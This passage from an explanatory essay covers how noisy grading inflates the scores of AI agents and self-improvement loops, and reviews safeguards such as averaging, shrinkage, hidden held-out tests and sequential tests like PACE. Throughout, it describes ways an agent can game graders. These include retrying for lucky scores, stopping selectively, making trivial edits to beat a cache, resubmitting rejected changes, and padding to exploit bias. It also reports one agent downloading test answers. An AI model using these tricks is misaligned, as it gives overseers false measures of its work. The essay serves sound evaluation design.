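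Counting only the last score removes the gain if the agent sees no scores until it has finished, because the last score is then no more likely to be lucky than any other.

### Averages also leak if the agent chooses when to stop

The average of every score is still too high if the agent decides when to stop after seeing the results, even though it hides none of them.

The simplest example is a grader that only passes or fails work, and a piece of work that passes half the time. Grading it is like tossing a fair coin. Suppose the agent stops at the first pass and reports the share of its gradings that were passes. It stops after n gradings with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the share is then 1/n, so the average share is

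1/2 + (1/2 × 1/4) + (1/3 × 1/8) + … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Anyone who believes these reports will think the work passes 69% of the time. A limit of ten gradings hardly changes this figure, because the agent usually stops much earlier.

The bias arises because the agent treats early good luck and bad luck differently. It stops and reports 100% if the first grading is a pass, but continues if the first grading is a fail, so that later results dilute the fail.

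*Estimating π with a Coin* (Propp, 2026) shows that an agent can do better by stopping when passes first outnumber fails, which gives an average share of passes of π/4, or about 0.785. The best possible strategy is the solution to the Chow–Robbins game, in which a player tosses a fair coin, stops at any time and receives the proportion of heads. *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game* (Häggström and Wästlund, 2012) shows that this strategy averages about 0.793, only slightly more than Propp's simple rule.

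Häggström and Wästlund used a computer to find when the player should stop. With five heads and three tails, stopping is best, but with six heads and four tails, it is better to continue. After many tosses, the player should stop if the share of heads is above roughly

1/2 + 0.42/√n

which is 0.84 standard errors above one half. *On the Sn/n-Problem* (2019) notes that an optimal stopping rule also exists for much more general kinds of noise, so the leak is not peculiar to coins.

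For the essay, an agent can simply stop as soon as the running average is above 70, or after ten gradings. With normal noise, this strategy gives a reported average of 72.0, and a better strategy could raise it further. The gain is much smaller than when the best or last score counts, and it barely helps a weak essay reach a distant pass mark, but two points could easily change a ranking of similar agents.

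The remedy is to fix the number of gradings before the first one. If that isn't possible, a developer with many pieces of work can divide the total passes by the total gradings. For example, if each grading has a 50% chance of passing, an agent that stops at its first pass averages two gradings and one pass per piece, so the combined rate is correctly 50%. If the number of gradings is capped, this method works for any stopping rule, but it doesn't correct the score of any particular piece.

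### A new grading for the final version

An agent can practice freely without any gain from luck if only a new score, given after practice, counts. The agent names one final version, and the grader scores it again with fresh noise. The practice scores affect which version the agent chooses but not the noise in the new score.

This rule also keeps the benefit of best-of-n selection. In the earlier example with ten different essays, each graded once, the highest score averages 80.9, but a fresh grading of the winning essay averages 75.4, which is that essay's average true quality. If the first score counted instead, the agent would have to submit an essay before finding out which was best, and would average 70.

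Under this rule, regrading a single unchanged essay gains nothing, but repeated grading is useful for choosing among several. If the agent has each of the ten essays graded ten times and picks the one with the highest average, its final score rises from 75.4 to 77.3. This increase is entirely real, because the agent is better at finding its best essay.

A final grading removes the gain only if the agent can't withdraw the version it submitted. If it can see its final score and then name another version as final, each final grading is another try. With ten such claims on the same essay, the agent averages 77.7 if the best claim counts and 76.4 if the latest one does. The fixed seeds in the nanoGPT speedruns had a similar weakness, because an agent could keep making new claims.

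A more precise final grading makes repeated claims less likely to pass weak work. If each claim gets the average of four new scores, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5, and the essay at 70 has a 0.003% chance of passing per claim. With a hundred claims, it would pass at least once 0.3% of the time, compared with 90% when each claim gets one score. Repeated claims still help borderline work. An essay at 79 would pass 34% of the time on one claim and 99% of the time within ten.

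The rule can also fail when a developer compares several agents. Suppose twenty agents each submit an essay with a true quality of 70, and each essay gets one final grading. Every score is fair by itself, but the highest of the twenty averages 79.3. To avoid this bias, the developer has to grade the winning essay once more and report the new score.

### Storing scores and fixing the randomness

Developers can instead try to remove the fresh noise, for example by turning off the judge's random sampling. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) tested one judge on 30 answers, scoring each answer five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an answer's scores was 1.01 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at zero. If the noise is roughly normal, keeping the best of ten scores would add about 1.6 points at temperature 1 but only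 0.1 at zero. The judge's average scores ranked the answers equally well at all three temperatures.

Results vary between judges, though. At temperature zero, one of Yagubyan's judges still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions, and its verdicts on one of those 7 were evenly split. An agent graded on such a question could still get a different verdict by asking again.

Another method is to cache scores, which means storing the first score for each file and returning it whenever the agent submits that file again. For an identical file, this has the same effect as counting the first score. It also takes little compute, because the judge grades each file only once.

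An agent can still get around a cache with a trivial edit, such as an extra blank line. If the developer ignores spaces and comments when comparing files, the agent can rename a variable or replace a word with a synonym. To catch every paraphrase, the cache would have to check whether two texts mean the same thing, and it might then return an old score for a real improvement.

A developer can find out how much trivial edits could help an agent by testing the judge on them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes tests that change only an answer's layout, wording or length, after which a reliable judge should give the same score. It also describes a test that rewrites the answer so that it clearly breaks the marking instructions, after which the score should change. This second kind of test is necessary because a judge that gave every answer the same score would pass the first kind.

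If the judge's randomness is fixed, a trivial edit that gets a lucky score will get the same score when regraded. A long improvement loop can accumulate many such edits, which raise the score without improving quality. The developer can expose them by grading the final version with a new seed or new test questions.

Fixed randomness is still useful for comparing versions, provided that the versions share most of their luck. If the noise in two scores has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

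5 × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

When one version is truly 2 points better, a correlation of 0.9 between the random errors in the two scores raises its chance of getting the higher score from 61% to 81%. Giving both versions the same test questions can produce a high correlation, because an easy set of questions raises both scores. Using the same seed for a language-model judge may not produce one, because a small change in the essay can substantially change the judge's reasoning.

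### Fixed hidden tests in AIRA2

The best evidence that such rules help research agents comes from AIRA2, a system from Meta that builds machine-learning models. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the system on 30 Kaggle competitions. Eight agents work in parallel, each with its own graphics chip. They modify or combine earlier solutions, and the system is more likely to build on solutions with high scores.

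In earlier systems, agents divided the data into training and validation sets themselves and reported their own scores. A solution could therefore look better than its rivals because it had an easier validation set. AIRA2 replaces this with a protocol called Hidden Consistent Evaluation:

1. Before the search begins, the system randomly divides the labeled data into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final solution. Every solution uses the same division.
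2. Agents see the answers only for the training data.
3. A separate program scores each solution on the search set and tells the agents only the score.
4. When the search ends, the system picks the solution with the best score on the final-selection set, which has played no part until then.

The chosen solution then gets a new grade on the competition's own test set. The next table shows the average percentile rank on the competitions' leaderboards, where 100 is first place. All results are for AIRA2 running on Gemini 3.0 Pro.

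| Search time | With the protocol | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 |

These averages imply that the protocol added 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours. Elsewhere, Hambardzumyan and colleagues report gains of 13.0 and 18.4 points. The standard error of each average is about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either gain from the protocol. The system also kept improving after the first day with the protocol, but stopped improving without it.

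Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the agents' own evaluations, arguing that lucky validation sets misdirected the search. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate luck because it removed every part of the protocol at once. Without the protocol, the agents also controlled the scoring code, and the researchers saw cases in which a bug in that code produced a perfect score and ruined the rest of the search. Scoring by a separate program could prevent such bugs, but a fixed division of the data wouldn't.

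The timing also suggests that accumulated luck explains only part of the gap. The gap was already 16.5 points after three hours, so most of it didn't depend on a long search. To separate the causes, researchers could keep the outside scoring but divide the data differently for each solution, or keep the division fixed and let agents score themselves.

In the experiment, choosing the final solution by its score on the search set worked almost as well as using a separate, unseen set, and performance continued to rise with either. The agents therefore don't seem to have overfitted the search set much, and the separate set probably accounts for little of the benefit. It could matter more in longer searches or with smaller datasets. Picking the final solution by the test scores themselves would have gained only about 4 more points.

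The protocol requires someone to divide the data for each task, and the agents can't train on a fifth of the labeled data. It also can't stop agents from finding answers that are available elsewhere. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but an audit found problems with 5 of these. In one, the agent downloaded the test answers from a public repository and got a perfect score.

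### How drug regulators limit retesting

Drug manufacturers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Before selling a batch, they test whether it meets its specifications, such as containing 90% to 110% of the stated amount of active ingredient. If a batch fails, it may be bad, or the laboratory may have made a mistake. A manufacturer that retests failed batches until they pass will eventually release bad ones.

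One issue in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (1993) was whether a single failing test result was enough to fail a batch. The government had asked the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey to stop Barr, a manufacturer, from selling many of its products. It argued that one failing result was enough unless the manufacturer could show that the result was invalid. Barr argued that a batch failed only if further tests confirmed the first result.

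The court accepted neither position entirely. It called the government's approach extreme and allowed retesting, but only after an investigation into the failure had begun. It also ruled that a manufacturer's procedure must set in advance the point at which testing ends. If the results are still unsatisfactory at that point, the manufacturer has to reject the batch.

The court did not set a fixed number of retests, because it thought the right number depended on the product's history and the type of test. But it said that three passes out of four, or five out of six, would not be enough to overcome an unexplained failure, while seven out of eight possibly would. It also restricted taking new material from a batch when the original sample had failed; the manufacturer would usually need evidence that the original sample was unrepresentative.

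According to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) incorporated parts of the ruling into its guide for inspecting laboratories. The agency's current recommendations are in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), which calls repeated testing until a pass "testing into compliance". It advises manufacturers to

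- set the maximum number of retests in advance, in a written procedure
- choose that number according to how variable the test is, and not change it in response to the results
- discard a failing result only if there is evidence of an error that could have caused it
- report every result, including the failures, and consider all of them when deciding whether to release the batch.

The guidance permits averaging when the written test method specifies in advance how many measurements to average and how much they may vary. It does not permit a manufacturer to average a failing result with later retests. For example, results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which is just within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average, but they suggest the test may be unreliable.

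There is also a statistical reason for this restriction, which is that averaging in retests only after a failure is a form of optional stopping. Suppose a judge grades an essay with a true quality of 79 and, if it fails, grades it twice more and averages all three scores. The essay passes 54% of the time, compared with 42% if the judge grades it once and 36% if the judge always averages three scores.

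The FDA gives an example of a batch that a manufacturer might reasonably release despite a failed test. The first result is 89.5%, just below the limit, but seven retests are all between 98.8% and 99.1%. Investigators find no laboratory error and no sign of a problem in the manufacturing records or other tests. Seven of the eight results pass, the same proportion that the court thought might be enough.

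We can apply that standard to the essay judge by requiring seven passes in a row after a first failure. Retesting under this rule raises the chance of passing by only about 0.1 percentage points for an essay with a true quality of 79. An essay at 90 fails its first grading 2.3% of the time, and it passes all seven retests in 85% of those cases. For an essay at 85 that fails its first grading, the figure is only 30%. The rule doesn't prevent lucky first passes, because only a failure triggers retests, although the FDA advises caution when a passing result is close to the limit.

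## Which scoring methods hold up under repeated tries?

Seven good retests can outweigh one bad result because several measurements are more reliable than one. A developer can likewise base every score on several measurements, so that lucky scores are rarer or count for less.

### Averaging several gradings

The simplest method is to grade each submission m times and count only the average, which divides the standard deviation of independent noise by √m. The table shows the chance that an essay in the running example gets at least one false pass in 100 submissions when graded this way.

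| Gradings averaged per submission | True quality 70 | True quality 75 | True quality 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 16 | almost zero | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | almost zero | almost zero | 90% |
| 400 | almost zero | almost zero | 0.3% |

Halving an essay's distance from the pass mark quadruples the number of gradings needed for the same protection. Averaging can therefore stop clearly weak work with a modest number of gradings, but stopping work that is one point short takes hundreds of gradings per submission.

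Averaging several gradings per submission is still better than grading each submission once. With 100 gradings in total, the essay at 70 has a 90% chance of passing at least once if each grading is a separate submission, but only a 0.08% chance if the judge averages them in groups of four. Averaging also helps good essays pass, whereas raising the pass mark would make them fail more often.

Averaging does less to prevent inflated scores. The best of 100 four-grading averages is still 76.3 on average, compared with 82.5 for the best of 100 single scores. Averaging also can't remove noise that the gradings share. If half the noise variance is common to all gradings in a session, averaging four gradings from one session reduces the standard deviation from 5 to only about 4, instead of 2.5. An agent that makes 100 submissions in separate sessions would then have a 44% chance of getting the essay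 at 70 past the mark at least once.

### Shrinking scores toward the average

If a judge knows how good essays usually are, it can treat an unusually high score as partly luck. For a group of essays whose true qualities have mean μ and variance t², the shrunken score is

μ + b × (average score − μ), where b = t² / (t² + s²/m)

Here s² is the noise variance of one grading and m is the number of gradings. This is the formula for a winner's true gain, used as a scoring rule. If essays average 70, and true quality and grading noise both have a standard deviation of 5, a single score of 80 shrinks to 75. An average of 80 over four gradings shrinks only to 78, because it is less likely to be due to luck.

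If every score counts toward the average, an agent can't mislead the judge by choosing when to stop. Among essays that end with a shrunken score of 75, true quality averages 75 whatever the stopping rule, for the same reason that the stopping rule drops out of a Bayes factor. But if the agent reports only its best score, shrinkage corrects for the luck of a single grading, even though the agent picked from many. For the essay with a true quality of 70, the best of 100 scores would shrink from 82.5 to 76.3, which is still far too high.

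Shrinkage also depends on comparing the essay with the right group. If the true scores of an agent's essays average 60, shrinking their measured scores toward 70 raises most of them. When every essay has the same number of gradings and equal noise, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so it corrects the winner's score but doesn't help find a better winner.

### Lower confidence bounds

A lower confidence bound is a score minus an allowance for bad luck in measurement. With normal noise, the 95% bound is

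average score − 1.64 × s/√m

A judge that passes an essay only if this bound reaches 80 gives a false pass at most 5% of the time, however close the essay's true score is to 80. With four gradings, the average has to reach 84.1 for the bound to reach 80, so an essay with a true score of 79 passes 2% of the time. Averaging alone can't guarantee the 5% limit.

The 5% limit applies to each submission, so an essay just below 80 would still almost certainly pass within 100 tries. To limit the chance of any false pass in 100 tries to 5%, the judge can use the Bonferroni correction and allow 0.05% per try. The average of four gradings then has to reach 88.2, and a good essay with a true quality of 85 passes only 10% of the time. More gradings per submission let the judge keep this strict limit and reject fewer good essays. With 16 gradings, the required average is 84.1 and the same essay passes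 76% of the time.

These bounds are suited to deciding whether one piece of work reaches a fixed threshold. They are less reliable for picking the best of many candidates, as the earlier result from Azizzadenesheli and colleagues shows.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

An improvement loop can compare a new version with the old one more precisely if it runs both on the same tasks. Suppose the old version solves 60% of tasks and the new one solves 64%. Only the new one solves 12% of the tasks, and only the old one solves another 8%. The measured difference has a standard deviation of 4.5 points if both versions run on the same 100 tasks, and 6.9 points if each runs on its own 100. With separate tasks, each version would need more than twice as many to match the precision of the paired comparison.

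The standard paired test ignores ties and counts wins and losses. If the change makes no difference, each untied task is like a fair coin toss, so the chance of five wins out of five is 3.1%.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used this test in a loop that trained an image classifier. In each round, the loop trained three versions at different learning rates and picked the one that did best on a set of development images. It then compared that version with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a separate set. The first winner had 3,941 wins and 954 losses, so the loop kept it. The second had scored 0.43 percentage points better on the development images, but it had 401 wins and 405 losses on the separate set, so the loop rejected it. On a third set of images, it was only 0.04 points better than the current model, so rejecting it gave up almost no improvement.

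Pairing can't remove noise that changes on every run. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports that an unchanged agent solved 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks in three runs, even though the outcomes of 20 tasks changed across the runs. With 33 paired tasks run once each, the smallest gain a test would detect 80% of the time was about 25 percentage points. Running each task three times reduced this to 14.

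### PACE, a test that can stop at any time

The ordinary paired test is valid only if the developer fixes the number of tasks in advance. Checking after every task and stopping at a good moment would bring back the false positives of optional stopping. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposed a test for self-improving agents that allows a check after every task. It works like a series of bets:

1. Set the evidence to 1.
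2. Run the old and new versions on the same task. If both succeed or both fail, go on to the next task.
3. If only the new version succeeds, multiply the evidence by 1.5. If only the old one succeeds, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the change as soon as the evidence reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, keep the old version.

Eight straight wins are enough to accept the new version, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6. With one loss, it needs ten wins. The ordinary test would accept it after five straight wins, so being able to stop at any time requires three more.

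The chance of accepting a change that is no better is at most 5%. For such a change, each untied task has at most a 50% chance of being a win, so the average multiplier is at most

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

The evidence starts at 1, so its average can never rise above 1. This is still true if we freeze the evidence when it first reaches 20, because freezing it is the same as multiplying by 1 from then on. Let P be the chance that it ever reaches 20. The evidence is never negative, so its average is at least 20 × P. Therefore

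20 × P ≤ 1, so P ≤ 5%

This argument is a case of Ville's inequality. It holds for any number of tasks, so the developer can stop whenever the evidence is sufficient. The bound is fairly tight. For a change that has no effect, the chance of acceptance with unlimited tasks is between 3.3% and 5%, because the evidence is always between 20 and 30 when the test accepts.

The proof assumes that earlier results don't make a useless change more likely to win on the next task. This assumption can fail if the loop keeps using the same validation tasks and the changes start to fit them. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover this case.

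The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, because the evidence resets to 1 for each new one. With 20 useless candidates, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 64%, as with 20 separate significance tests. An agent could exploit this by submitting trivially changed copies of a rejected version as new candidates.

PACE can also miss real improvements, even with unlimited tasks. If the new version wins a share q of the untied tasks, the evidence tends to grow only if

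q × ln 1.5 + (1 − q) × ln 0.5 > 0

which requires q to be above 63%. In the running example, an essay that is truly 2 points better gets the higher score in 61% of paired gradings. Its evidence tends to shrink, and PACE would accept it less than two-thirds of the time however many gradings it used.

Smaller bets solve this problem but take longer. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the better essay would pass after about 120 pairs of gradings, and even an essay that won every time would need 17 wins. A developer who doesn't know how large the gain will be can make bets of several sizes and average the evidence from all of them. The combined evidence still starts at 1, and a useless change can't raise its expected value, so the 5% limit holds. Wu and colleagues combined bets this way in some of their experiments.

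### PACE against keeping every higher score

ZayxShawn compared PACE with greedy acceptance, which keeps any change that raises the validation score. Another language model proposed changes to the prompts that small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, used to solve school mathematics problems. Each loop had 40 validation problems, and a separate set of 120 measured whether each accepted change had really helped.

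In the first experiment, the starting prompt included a harmful instruction, so there was one large improvement to find. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Model size | Rule | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes that did not help | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
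| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

The difference in final gain for the larger model is uncertain because the greedy runs had a standard deviation of 30 points. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early. But an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well on accuracy, so the paired comparison may explain most of the benefit.

The second experiment had no planted improvement, and the models answered at temperature 0.7, which made their scores noisy. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not help. The smallest model ended 4.9 points worse than it started. PACE accepted less than one change per run and left accuracy almost unchanged. The results were similar on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions.

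One independent researcher ran these experiments, using one family of small models and changing only prompts. The planted improvement was also far larger than most real ones. When ZayxShawn made the harmful instruction milder, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14. If each of the 40 problems counts once, PACE accepts a change only if it has at least eight more wins than losses, a lead of 20 points. It would almost never accept an improvement of 3 or 4 points, a typical lead for a new method in published comparisons.

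### One error budget for a whole run

To limit false acceptances over a whole run, a developer can divide one error budget among all the tests. Wu and colleagues allow the kth test an error rate of

5% / (k × (k + 1))

These rates never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and all the intermediate terms cancel. The chance of any false acceptance in the whole run can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, so it is also at most 5%. The next table applies this budget to PACE's bets.

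| Test | Allowed error rate | Evidence needed | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 120 | 12 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 |

The number of wins needed grows slowly, but a loop with few validation tasks may soon be unable to accept anything. In one of Wu's simulations, with up to 512 observations per test, a small real improvement had a 28.7% chance of acceptance at a 5% error rate. At the error rate allowed for the tenth test, the chance was 4.6%, and even the best possible test would have accepted the improvement only 14.6% of the time.

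Wu and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulated loops that adjusted a numerical program over 40 rounds. When the loops accepted changes after a quick check on eight tasks, 76.5% kept at least one change that was not an improvement. With the run-wide budget, none did, and the final success rate was 77.7% rather than 75.8%. But the budget took 8.9 times as many evaluations, and testing each change separately at 5% did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations than the budget. In another set of simulations, the run-wide budget prevented more errors than separate tests, but nearly all of these errors were accepting changes that had no effect. The budget also rejected more real improvements, so the loops ended with worse programs.

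A less strict goal is to limit the share of accepted changes that are bad, instead of the chance of accepting even one. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, designed a method called TRUST for this goal. Each acceptance makes more of the error budget available for later tests, because one mistake among ten accepted changes matters less than one among two. They compared TRUST with other rules on three benchmarks and two models, with five runs of 30 rounds for each combination. The table shows their average results, with the less strict of two versions of the run-wide budget.

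| Rule | Accepted changes that did not help | Helpful changes accepted | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 51% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 points |
| Run-wide budget | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14% | 24.8 points |

PACE rejected more than 90% of helpful changes but gained almost as much as greedy acceptance, presumably because a few large improvements provided most of the gain. The run-wide budget was so strict that it accepted only three changes across all runs. Greedy acceptance had a higher final gain than TRUST in two of the six combinations, so removing false acceptances doesn't always produce a better agent.

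TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings used, the guarantee is only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes lower the true score by 10 points or more. TRUST also assumes a limit on how much reusing the validation tasks inflates scores, and the researchers don't know how to find the right limit from data.

Testing a batch of changes together can reduce the number of runs that strict rules require. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced BranchCert, which runs the old version once per task and compares every candidate with that result. It takes the tasks in random order and stops when it has enough evidence to accept one candidate or reject them all. An advanced version also uses scores from earlier rounds to predict the results and bets only on the prediction errors. Bad predictions make the test slower but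 don't weaken its guarantee.

The test of BranchCert used six loops in which a 9-billion-parameter model rewrote its own prompt. A candidate qualified if it was at least 2 points better at mathematics and no more than 2 points worse on general knowledge. BranchCert needed an average of 19.4% of all possible scores per round and made no mistakes in 384 trials, with an error budget of 5% per loop. A quick check on three tasks of each kind accepted an unqualified candidate in 57.8% of trials. With ten tasks, the rate rose to 78.6%, probably because ties, which count as rejections, were less common.

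In new loops with equal budgets, BranchCert raised mathematics accuracy by 11.2 points, while the three-task check lowered it by 0.8, averaged over only three runs. BranchCert's guarantee also assumes that the first score for each version and task is correct. It therefore accounts for bad luck in which tasks have been tried so far, but not for differences in score when the same version reruns a task.

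### Margins and retests based on measured noise

Many loops use a simpler rule. They measure the grader's noise and ignore gains smaller than some multiple of it. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of agents that run long series of experiments, sets the margin at two standard deviations of a single run. The system accepts larger gains at once. For a smaller gain, it runs the new program again with another seed and accepts the change only if both runs beat the current best program. It estimates the noise from repeated runs it collects along the way, so it doesn't need separate experiments.

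This rule is weaker than it sounds because the current program's score is noisy too. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation 1.4 times that of one score, so a useless change exceeds the margin about 8% of the time. If the current program's score comes from one ordinary run, the rule as a whole accepts about 35% of useless changes, compared with 50% for greedy acceptance.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, were much stricter. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search for the best way to train programs that steer a spacecraft. After each search, they retrained the leading configurations on ten new seeds and judged them only by their new averages. This changed the winner in both problems they studied. On a docking task, where lower scores are better, the original winner had scored 0.33 but averaged 0.61 on the new seeds, and a configuration that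 averaged 0.38 replaced it.

Jain and Linares also required the new average to beat a baseline by two standard deviations of a single run. With ten runs of each, that is about 4.5 times the standard error of the difference, so a useless change would almost never pass. But a real improvement of one standard deviation would also pass only about 1% of the time. The strictness did no harm here because the two final configurations beat the baseline by 15 and 5 standard deviations. Retesting only at the end can also be too late. In the protein searches described earlier, it recovered only about a quarter of the loss from choosing the wrong candidate.

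Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, set a tolerance band by running an unchanged agent several times and measuring how much its score varied. On Terminal-Bench, the band was three passes out of 178 attempts. Score gains within the band don't count, so a change with such a gain must reduce computing costs or add a new kind of component to be accepted. A change is rejected if it scores below the best result so far by more than the band, which prevents small losses that each look like noise from adding up.

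The band may be too narrow to stop most lucky gains. If scores are as noisy as Zeng and colleagues found on the same benchmark, more than a quarter of useless changes would exceed it. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* reports a similar rate, 28%, for its margin of three extra successes. That margin is deliberately loose because the study uses it only to decide what the loop keeps and bases its conclusions on separate tests.

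### False passes against missed gains

With a fixed number of gradings, a stricter rule reduces false passes but misses more real improvements. *ScienceClaw* (2026), a benchmark for agents that revise themselves, gives a simple example. Suppose a change affects two validation tasks, and luck alone improves each result 10% of the time and worsens it 10% of the time. The revision loop accepts a useless change 17% of the time if it requires only a net gain, and 1% of the time if it requires both tasks to improve. But for a change that improves each task 50% of the time and worsens it 10% of the time, the stricter rule lowers the acceptance rate from 65% to 25%.

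Which error is worse depends on the consequences. A false acceptance may do little harm if the change has no effect and the developer tests the final version separately. It matters more if the change makes the agent less safe or if the developer publishes the score. A missed gain may be temporary because the loop can propose the change again, but each new proposal is another chance for a useless change to be accepted.

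More gradings can reduce both errors, but they may be impractical. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a system with an error budget and tests that can stop at any time. The paper's main coding experiments left out the test for changes to the agent's own software because it took too long to run.

Noise also makes it hard to tell whether a new selection rule helps. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents proposed at least five rules for overriding the top score when candidates were nearly tied, which could counter the winner's curse. The self-improvement loop rejected them all, although the best scored only 0.007 below the existing version, a difference well within the noise.

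### Bias remains

None of these methods can distinguish a real improvement from a score gain that exploits the grader's bias. Suppose padding an essay adds 2 points to its expected score without making it better. The padded essay gets the higher score 61% of the time with one grading of each version, and 87% of the time with 16 gradings of each. Averaging reduces noise, which makes the shortcut easier for a loop to find and keep. The spreadsheet trick that raised scores by about 30 points would pass almost any of these tests, because the gain came from a fault in the grader rather than from noise.

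Xia and colleagues therefore have a language model read each proposed change before grading and reject any that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. When they removed this check along with their noise and cost rules, the average score rose from 90.5 to 91.5 on the tasks used for improvement but fell from 43.6 to 41.0 on three other benchmarks. The experiment doesn't show how much of that drop came from bias and how much from noise, but the gain on the original tasks didn't carry over to the other benchmarks.
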